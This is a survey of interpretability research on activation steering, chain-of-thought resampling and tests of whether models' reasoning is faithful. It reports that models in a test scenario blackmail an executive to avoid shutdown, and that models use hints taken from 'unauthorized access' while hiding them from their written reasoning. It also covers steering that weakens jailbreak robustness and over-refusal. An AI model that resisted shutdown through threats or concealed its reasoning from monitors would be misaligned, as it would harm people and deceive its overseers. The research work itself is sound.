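Another way to combine the differences is to take their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. In the ideal case the differences don't vary at all, so this direction doesn't exist. In real data, it may have little to do with the behaviour. Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, tuning the strength separately for each method. The mean gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal, it reached 90%, compared with 64% for the principal component and 80% for a vector taken from a trained classifier. On survival instinct,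 the figures were 64%, 58% and 44%, in the same order. These results support using the mean for a high average score, but they don't show how many individual answers moved the wrong way.

### A precise average that is wrong for a fifth of cases

Suppose 80% of the pairs differ by +u and 20% by −u, where u is a unit vector. The mean difference is 0.8u − 0.2u = 0.6u. Each difference along u is either +1 or −1, so the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The standard error with 500 pairs is 0.8/√500, or about 0.04, by the square-root rule. Another sample of 500 pairs would almost certainly give a mean between 0.5u and 0.7u.

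Adding 0.6u to the activations of new cases that divide in the same way moves 80% of them closer to their targets, reducing the distance from 1 to 0.4. It moves the other 20% away from their targets, raising the distance from 1 to 1.6. The average squared distance still falls, from 1 to 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64, so the steering looks successful.

Taking the principal component would not solve the problem. The pairs vary only along u, so the component would lie exactly along u, but steering with it would still give every case the same push. The component also doesn't determine whether to push towards +u or −u.

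Collecting more pairs would only make the figure of 0.6 more precise. A vector can therefore be very stable even when the activation differences behind it point in different directions, and this happens in real models. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made steering vectors for 36 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which raises the similarity somewhat. Yet steering moved 3% to 50% of the test prompts in the wrong direction, depending on the dataset.

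### The first measurements on individual prompts

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how the effect of steering varies from prompt to prompt. It covered 40 datasets, mostly about personality traits and attitudes, and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B.

A prompt's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to its logit differences at seven strengths of the steering vector, from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5. The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. If it rises steadily from 1 at λ = 0 to 3 at λ = 1, the steerability is 2. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

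A dataset's steerability is the slope for the mean logit difference, which equals the mean of the slopes for individual prompts. A dataset with a slope of +2 on 80% of its prompts and −2 on the rest therefore has a fairly good steerability score of 1.2.

Steerability varied widely between prompts in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Where the typical effect was weak, the prompts often fell into two clusters, sometimes with one at negative steerability, and the average described neither cluster.

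Repeating the calculation on the same prompt would give the same slope, so the variation isn't measurement noise. The share of anti-steerable prompts is a crude measure, though, because it gives tiny and large reversals equal weight, and a reversal doesn't always change the model's answer.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomized which letter stood for the behaviour, and whether "Yes" or "No" did, so that the letters and words would cancel out of the average. The models still responded more strongly to the vector when the intended answer had a particular letter or word. Steering worked better on a dataset about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) when the intended answer was B, and on one about self-awareness when it was A. This bias accounted for much of the variance between prompts in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained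 in others. Balancing the pairs can keep the letter out of the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector regardless of which letter is the intended answer. Balancing also hides the bias from anyone who looks only at the dataset's average.

Whether a behaviour was steerable depended more on the dataset than on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models. Tan and colleagues suggest that an unsteerable behaviour may not correspond to any single direction, or may combine several behaviours that the model treats separately. The second possibility would be the kind of heterogeneity in the worked example.

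When the researchers added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, datasets that had been steerable without them mostly remained so, although steering was somewhat weaker on average. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

All of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, which may overstate how well the method works. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) describes a stricter evaluation, designed around open-ended text, in which contrastive activation addition was less effective for a variety of behaviours than earlier work had reported.

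### What predicts unreliable steering

Braun looked for warning signs in the activations used to make the vectors. One measure was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger average steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

Disagreement also shortens the vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Braun divided the length of each difference by the length of their mean. This ratio averages 1 if the differences are identical and grows as more of them cancel. It averaged about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, the average cosine similarity would be 1 divided by the ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and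 under 0.25 for the least.

The average cosine similarity in the worked example is 0.6, which is higher than in even the best real datasets. Their lower averages don't necessarily mean that more than a fifth of their pairs point the wrong way. An average of 0.25 could come from a mixture of 62.5% +u and 37.5% −u, or from pairs that share the same small component and differ only in a large part perpendicular to it, in which case no pair would oppose the vector. A researcher has to look at the individual cosines, or better, at the effect on individual prompts, to tell these cases apart.

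Braun also found that the lengths of the differences had a single peak in every dataset, and argued from this that distributions with several peaks were not the cause of unreliable steering. But +u and −u have the same length, so the lengths would still have a single peak if the differences formed two opposed groups.

Another useful predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. Braun projected all of the activations onto the steering vector and calculated

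d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)),

the distance between the two groups relative to their spread. A higher d′ also predicted stronger and more reliable steering.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this work to 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. It correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models and 0.76 overall, and still at 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. Directional agreement did nearly as well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.82.

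With a correlation of 0.76, the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation, so it is a useful first check before steering a model. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai predicted the slope for the average prompt. A dataset with a good average slope can still contain many anti-steerable prompts, so Braun's results are more relevant to reliability.

Raising the agreement between pairs doesn't necessarily improve steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Some versions put an instruction or a few worked examples before each question to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The thesis reports that these additions made the agreement between pairs much higher. With some of these prompts, a vector from only 10 pairs was almost the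 same as the vector from 500. But no version clearly steered better than the others, and every version moved between 29% and 43% of the test prompts the wrong way. A likely explanation is that the added text contributes a similar difference to every pair, which raises the agreement even though the part of each difference that comes from the behaviour is no more consistent.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

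Successful steering with an averaged vector doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, because very different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Across the seven kinds of prompt, the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is almost perpendicular. All seven kinds of vector still increased the intended behaviour on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The vectors are not interchangeable, though, because their effects on individual prompts were much less similar, and some were negatively correlated.

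Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, reports a far more extreme case in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations contain 2,048 numbers. The experiment began with a vector that made the model write code when added at layer 8. An optimiser then searched for more vectors one at a time, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones but producing activations at layer 16 similar to those the first vector produced. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code.

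With the average of the first 20 vectors, the model gave its ordinary response, with no code. A commenter on the post pointed out a geometric reason that partly explains this. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length L has length L/√n. The original vector had length 7, but later ones needed a length of around 20 and stopped working when Jacob G-W scaled them down to 7. Averaging 20 vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length about 4.5, which is probably too short to have much effect. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, they did produce code. The same correction gave less consistent results for vectors that produced other behaviours.

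The unscaled average of the 800 vectors doesn't work, which suggests that the model's response depends on more than the size of a vector's component along a single "write code" direction. If each vector worked because it contained a little of that direction, the typical cosine would be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, because the squared cosines between perpendicular vectors and any fixed direction can't add up to more than 1. A component that small might be enough to affect the model, and averaging would preserve it. If every vector had a component of 0.7 along the shared direction, so would their average, and the average should have worked without rescaling.

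This was an informal experiment on one small model, and Jacob G-W did not settle on an explanation. The vectors came from an optimiser rather than from averaged pairs. But the result is a clear reason not to infer how a model works from the fact that a vector changes its behaviour, because later layers can evidently turn many different changes at layer 8 into much the same output.

A measure can predict steerability well without showing that the model uses the steering direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations by combining a known "true" direction with other features. Their signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the averaged vector matched the true direction. This is encouraging, but the simulation assumes that a single true direction exists. For real models, they say it is unclear whether the separation they measure reflects a mechanism the model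 uses or only the geometry of its activations.

A more direct test would remove the direction during ordinary runs and check whether the behaviour disappears. Even if it did, the result would need careful interpretation, because an intervention can work through parts of a network that are normally inactive. An intervention using a difference in means did this in the tiny network that Grant and colleagues built.

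### Cleaning the average

If a steering vector fails because the average includes irrelevant features, filtering them out should help. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt at this by subtracting the mean of all the training activations. This is useful when a researcher has examples of the behaviour but no matching negative examples. It makes no difference with contrastive pairs, because subtracting the same mean from both activations leaves their difference unchanged.

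In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a more selective filter. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. The one they used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features. For each behaviour, they kept the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, set the rest to zero, rebuilt the activations and computed the difference in means as usual.

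Each vector was tested on 50 prompts. The success rate is the difference between the number of outputs that show the intended behaviour with steering and the number that show it without steering, divided by 50.

| Behaviour | No filter | 1,000 features kept | 2,000 kept | 5,000 kept | 10,000 kept |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
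| Sycophancy | 16% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Short-sightedness | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Mean of the six | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The filter improved five of the six behaviours when each was given its best setting, but choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results favours the filter. With 1,000 features for every behaviour, the average gain was 3.7 percentage points, or about two prompts in 50, and with 5,000 features the average fell slightly. A rate of 20% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also found that success generally fell as they put more of the discarded features back, which is some evidence that those features interfere.

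Even a perfect filter of this kind would not fix the problem in the worked example. It selects features by their average difference, so it would keep u, discard everything else and return 0.6u again. It would also remove any feature whose differences cancel across the pairs, even one that matters on every prompt. Filtering can remove features unrelated to the behaviour, but it doesn't help when the features behind the behaviour vary from pair to pair.

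### More than one direction

When pairs disagree, one response is to use several vectors instead of one. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to steer several behaviours at once. Combining the behaviours' vectors into one was largely unsuccessful, but adding them separately at different places in the model was promising. This avoids merging behaviours, but each vector could still average over pairs that disagree.

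Other methods make the change depend on the input. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues mention several that multiply the activation by a matrix as well as adding a vector. They are unsure whether their findings about unreliability apply to these methods.

In the worked example, suppose another part of the activation, s, is +1 in the cases that need +u and −1 in the cases that need −u. Such a method could then add s × u, which would be exactly right for every case. This requires that the model already represent the distinction somewhere before steering and that the researcher have enough data to find it. A more flexible method can also more easily fit chance features of the training pairs, as Braun notes.

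### Steering against needless refusals

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it often makes them refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether steering can reduce these needless refusals without weakening the necessary ones. They used four chat models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters and five steering methods, including difference in means.

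Their evaluation measured efficacy, meaning whether the model answers more of the harmless requests, and three kinds of specificity, meaning whether everything else stays the same. The first kind covered the model's fluency and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics. The second was whether it still refused ordinary harmful requests, and the third was whether it still refused such requests when they came with hostile text designed to get around its safeguards.

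Goyal and Daumé found that most of the methods reduced needless refusals, including on a second set of harmless requests unlike those used to make the vectors. General abilities and refusal of ordinary harmful requests mostly held up, with some exceptions in the two Llama models. But steering made the models less robust to hostile prompts, a problem the other tests did not reveal. The safety score on these prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though the researchers had designed the vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests. They also report a loss of robustness when steering models away from answers unfaithful to the information provided.

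The average over ordinary harmful requests described those requests well. Testing more of them would not have revealed the problem, because the hostile prompts came from a different population. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for hostile prompts lay much closer to those for harmless requests. They suggest that a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects hostile prompts.

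The vector reduces needless refusals, but its side effects make it doubtful that averaging has isolated a separate direction for "needless refusal" in the model.

One of the five methods, which other researchers introduced in 2025, tries to isolate such a direction with two averages. It computes one mean difference for needless refusals and another for justified ones, then subtracts from the first its component along the second. When steering, it removes each activation's component along the resulting direction rather than adding the same vector to every activation, so the size of the change depends on the input. All four models lost less robustness with this method than with difference in means, but they still lost some.

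## Resampling a chain of thought

Steering changes a model's activations, but researchers can also change its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. This text differs from run to run, so each chain is one sample from a distribution.

Suppose a model that manages a company's email writes "I must survive" in its chain of thought and then blackmails an executive. The model might have done the same without that sentence, so a single chain of thought doesn't show that the sentence made blackmail more likely. Testing this requires sampling many continuations from the same point, some with the sentence and some without, and comparing how often they lead to blackmail.

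### Keeping a prefix and sampling the rest

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the standard procedure in *Thought Anchors*. To test a sentence S, they cut the chain off just before S and have the model write 100 continuations, each running to a final answer. They repeat this with S included and compare the two sets of answers.

Some of the continuations without S begin with a close paraphrase of it, which makes the two sets look alike even if S matters. The researchers therefore count only continuations whose first sentence, T, differs in meaning from S, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of S is the KL divergence between the two answer distributions:

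importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | T replaces S, T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

If only 5 of the 100 replacements differ from S, the first distribution is based on 5 answers. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about 10 answers.

The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten mathematics problems that it solved on 25–75% of attempts. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect chain. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence with 100 continuations each takes about 14,400 continuations per chain.

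One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three. At sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer of 19 bits rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the chain and forces an immediate answer, did not detect this sentence's effect because the model had not yet done the conversion.

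On average, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had higher resampling scores than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The forced-answer test instead ranked calculations highest. These results are compatible because most continuations carry out the same calculation once a plan is in the text, so a calculation can get a low resampling score even if the answer depends on it.

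### Signed effects and how many samples they need

KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it. It also counts movement between wrong answers. If a sentence leaves the right answer at 50% but changes two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.42.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a signed measure called the advantage:

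A(S) = P(answer | prefix and S) − P(answer | prefix).

The answer being measured can be the correct one or the one the original chain gave. In one geometry problem, a step where the model proposed checking the problem setup had an advantage of zero. A later step, where it proposed checking the coordinates of one point, raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%, though the two steps look equally important in the text.

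Comparing 50 continuations from before a step with 50 from after it can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more in the probability of the final answer. Detecting a 10-point change requires about 392 continuations on each side. Du and colleagues assume that the probability stays level between occasional jumps, which lets them pool all the continuations on each side of a jump. A level stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 continuations. Using this method, they found that about 2% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 points.

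They also gave the chains to other language models and asked which steps mattered. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise in the labels allowed. Models trained for the task did much better on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but on correct chains they still reached only 10–20% of the attainable score. Reading a correct chain is therefore a poor way to find the steps that led to the right answer.

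Because the method assumes occasional jumps, it can miss gradual changes. The advantages of successive steps add up to the total change, so 40 steps that each add one point can raise a probability from 50% to 90% without any step passing the 10-point threshold. When Du and colleagues simulated a rise spread over five steps, their method wrongly credited a single step 81% of the time. They estimate that such gradual rises occur in only a small minority of real chains. But with its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59% of its wrong answers through a rise in which no single step contributed half of the increase.

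### Did the stated reason cause the blackmail?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a case where the stated reason matters for safety. It adapted a test scenario in which an AI system called Alex reads a company's email and learns that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair, and their chains of thought often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

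The researchers collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama-based model from Nvidia and DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

The importance score from *Thought Anchors* was roughly the same for every kind of sentence, possibly because a deleted idea often returns a few sentences later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models recovered the right answer from the rest of the chain after researchers removed an important step.

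To deal with this, Macar and colleagues delete the idea repeatedly. They resample from the sentence, look for the closest match in the new text, and if it is similar enough, resample again from there. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is its resilience. They then recompute importance using only continuations in which nothing similar to S appears at any later point:

importance++(S) = KL[ p(answer | nothing like S from here on) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

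Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their corrected importance was only about 0.001–0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. When two outcomes are about equally likely, importance this low corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points, which is less than the typical difference between two samples of 100 from the same distribution. Inserting self-preservation sentences into the chains also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

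The correction introduces its own bias because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. Suppose a model blackmails in 60% of continuations whatever the next sentence is, and writes down a plan first in those continuations only. None of the continuations without a plan would include blackmail, so the comparison would be between blackmail rates of 0% and 60%, even though deleting the sentence changed nothing. This bias may account for some of the high score for planning. It is less likely to explain the low score for self-preservation, since this kind of selection would usually create an apparent effect.

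The result is good evidence that writing these sentences did little to cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence about whether the models were acting to avoid shutdown. The prompt describes the coming wipe and tells the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to pursue its goals, and this text is present in every continuation. A tendency to avoid shutdown could therefore affect the outcome without appearing in the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim that it settles the question.

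### Hand-written edits and resampled ones

Earlier studies often tested a chain of thought by inserting a sentence that the researchers had written. But the model might never have written that sentence there, just as a patched activation may be unlike any the network produces on its own. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model itself produced at that point. They sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

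The researchers ran the comparison on blackmail and a similar scenario about whistleblowing. The hand-written sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of either behaviour, and the same was true of sentences from other models' chains or from the same model's other chains. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when they inserted the sentences at random positions instead of the most important ones.

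The researchers also classified the text right after each insertion by whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan.

| Scenario | Ignored, hand-written | Ignored, resampled | Plan changed, hand-written | Plan changed, resampled |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
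| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan almost as often after a hand-written sentence as after a resampled one, but hand-written sentences changed the final outcome much less. This would happen if the model soon returned to its original plan. In mathematics, the models ignored resampled sentences more often than hand-written ones, so resampling doesn't always have the advantage.

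Resampling a sentence shows what would have followed if the chain had taken another course that was open to it. Developers need to know the effect of outside interference before they insert warnings into a model's reasoning, and hand-written edits measure that effect. A small effect from a hand-written edit is therefore poor evidence that the model's own reasoning doesn't matter.

### Influence spread over many sentences

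Another experiment in *Thought Branches* studied influence spread across multiple sentences. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For each i, they moved the first i sentences of each chain to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was moved. The rise was usually gradual, so scoring each sentence separately could give every sentence a low score and suggest that the hint had no effect on the reasoning. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often in chains with a hint.

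In a study of hiring bias, the researchers averaged across chains instead. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate, and generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, with one continuation from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" answers after each group. Sentences saying that the decision was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate for all eight résumés, by 1 to 7.5 points. Sentences saying that the job was mid-level raised it by about 1 point for one résumé and lowered it by 1 to 1.6 points for two others. Pooling the résumés would preserve the first effect and mostly cancel the second, although differences this small could also be noise.

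### Following the answers along a chain

Instead of testing sentences, a researcher can sample continuations at regular intervals and track how the distribution of answers changes. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, did this for sixteen open-weight models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. They sampled 16 continuations after every 16 tokens and estimated

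pₖ(a) = share of continuations from the first k tokens that end in answer a.

A common summary of such a distribution is its entropy, which is low when one answer dominates and high when many are about equally likely. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer dominates, so a chain that stays at 90% for the right answer throughout has the same entropy as one that stays at 90% for a wrong answer. The researchers found that chains from different models on the same question could have similar entropy throughout and still favour different answers.

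Final accuracy also hides differences in how chains reach the right answer. Some correct chains favoured it from the beginning, some came to favour it along the way, and some lost it and recovered it. Models with similar accuracy had quite different proportions of each.

The researchers also split the variation in each of their seven measures into parts. For each measure, the largest part came from differences between chains within one model and one set of questions. This part made up about two thirds of the variance in the number of answers still in contention. They take this as a sign that a model has no single characteristic way of reasoning on a task. But they sampled only one original chain per question, so this part also includes differences between questions and error from using only 16 continuations. Separating these would require several chains per question, as in Wang's analysis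 of repeated test runs.

The sampling error can be large. If two answers each have a constant probability of 50%, the leading answer will differ between two independent samples of 16 about 64% of the time, counting a tie as a separate result. A chain in which nothing changes would appear to switch its preferred answer at most checkpoints.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) avoid sampling error by reading the model's probabilities for the answer at the end of each step. They found that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps leave its probability unchanged. These probabilities show which answer the model favours at that step, while resampling estimates which answer it is likely to reach after more reasoning, so an answer can settle suddenly on the first measure and gradually on the second.

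### Branches that the average misses or merges

Suppose 2% of continuations from some prefix end in a threat. The probability that 16 continuations contain no threat is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. With 100 continuations, the probability is still 13%, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one threat requires 149.

Sampling at many points along the chain helps only if continuations from those points can still lead to the threat. Continuations from the same point share all the text before it, so if the threat depends on an unusual choice in the third sentence that this chain didn't make, continuations from the fiftieth may never produce the threat.

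Even with unlimited samples, a distribution over answers does not distinguish between chains that reach the same answer in different ways. *Global CoT Analysis*, an exploratory study of 1,000 chains per prompt, found two main strategies for the hexadecimal problem. One converts the number to decimal, and the other counts four bits per digit and removes the leading zero. Many chains switched between them several times. If both strategies led to 19 equally often, a sentence that switched every chain from one strategy to the other would have an importance of zero.

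The same could happen with blackmail. In half of its chains, a model might threaten Kyle to avoid being wiped, and in the other half to protect the company's old strategy. A sentence that changed the motive but not the blackmail rate would score zero, although the motive could well affect what the model does in another situation.

Bogdan and colleagues partly address this problem by measuring a sentence S's effect on later sentences as well as on the answer. Their score is the probability that a later sentence appears, in some wording, when S is kept, minus that probability when S is replaced. In a problem about counting the digits 4 and 8 in page numbers, one planning sentence raised the probability of a later sentence that started on the 4s by 0.39. These scores can distinguish strategies that reach the same answer, but they depend on a rule for deciding when two sentences mean the same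 thing.

### Agreement between chains

Researchers sampled several chains to improve answers before they did so to study reasoning. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples many chains and returns the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 chains raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method can work even if most chains are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered enough that the right one is still the most common.

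When the most common answer is wrong, more votes make the result worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this for small models on most hard science problems. Neither the level of agreement nor the models' token-level uncertainty could identify the problems where voting would help.

Agreement may also be weaker evidence for models that reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with the same weights and reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Voting still helped, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the model was mostly wrong. On that set, a vote among eight answers removed about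 a quarter of the errors with reasoning on or off.

None of this shows whether the chains agree in their reasoning. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that chains with the same answer can give contradictory explanations. It proposes scoring only the chains that support the most common answer, by comparing their claims one by one. A user could take a low score as a warning that the chains agree only on the answer, but chains that share the same mistake could still score high.

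### When to read one chain on its own

Resampling is currently the best behavioural test of whether a sentence in a chain affected the outcome, and it has overturned some natural readings, such as the idea that writing about survival caused the blackmail. But the importance scores all come from open-weight models, mostly small ones, on a few kinds of task. The method also takes too much computation for routine monitoring, and it works best when the outcome varies, because every sentence scores zero if the model gives the same answer in every continuation.

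A single chain is still enough to show that a model can do something. If one run in a thousand contains a plan to disable a monitoring system, that run will barely affect the average, but an investigator should read its chain in full, particularly if the model went on to act on the plan. However many other runs are harmless, that chain is still an accurate record of what the model wrote and did.

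Resampling can then help explain it. The investigator can sample 100 continuations from just before the plan appears. If 40 of them contain a similar plan, the unusual event happened earlier, and moving the starting point back will help find it. If none do, the plan was probably a rare draw even from that point, though a true rate of up to about 3% is still consistent with the result. Estimating much lower rates requires the methods for rare outputs in a later section.

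## Consistency scores under hints, edits and irrelevant text

Du and colleagues point out that most studies score a whole response or a whole model rather than resampling individual sentences. These studies mainly use two tests that need less computation than resampling. One adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. The other cuts short or corrupts the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Studies usually average each test's results over many questions, which can hide the questions where the reasoning is least informative.

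A related experiment adds irrelevant text to the prompt without editing the reasoning. A model's accuracy can stay almost the same while some of its answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing the hint test. They biased prompts towards a particular answer, for example through a pattern in the worked examples. Models often gave the biased answer but cited other reasons for it. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

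Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, and

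faithfulness rate = influential hints that the reasoning acknowledges / all influential hints.

One kind of hint only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five produced 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size explained little of this variation.

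The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 cases by a second method, which searched for keywords and passed any case without them to a panel of three language models. The table compares the two methods.

| Hint | Influential cases | Acknowledged (Sonnet judge) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) | Cases where neither found an acknowledgement |
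|--|--|--|--|--|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% | 152 |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% | 54 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% | 310 |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% | 318 |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% | 235 |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% | 1,069 |

The keyword method and the Sonnet judge differ most on the professor's opinion. The keyword method accepts any mention of the professor, while the Sonnet judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The keyword method passed 883 cases that the Sonnet judge failed, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the keyword method and seventh under the Sonnet judge.

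The overall rate gives more weight to hints that work more often. The last two kinds of hint have the highest rates under the Sonnet judge and make up 59% of the cases. If all five kinds counted equally, the overall rate would fall from 69.7% to 63.3%. A single model's rate can also vary widely between kinds of hint. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall but only 16.7% of those about its supposed earlier answer.

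Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An even mixture of the two would give a rate of about 48%, which is far from the rate for either kind of hint.

### The cases where silence matters most

The most worrying cases for safety are those where a model uses something it shouldn't and doesn't mention it in its reasoning. In 235 cases in Young's data, the model adopted an answer described as coming from unauthorized access, and neither method found an acknowledgement of this in its reasoning. If the reasoning had acknowledged the hint in all 235, the overall rate under the Sonnet judge would have risen by only 2.3 points. Someone investigating the model should therefore read these cases individually.

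Training can make models much less likely to mention the hints they use. Young reports that Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning in settings where exploiting hints could earn reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

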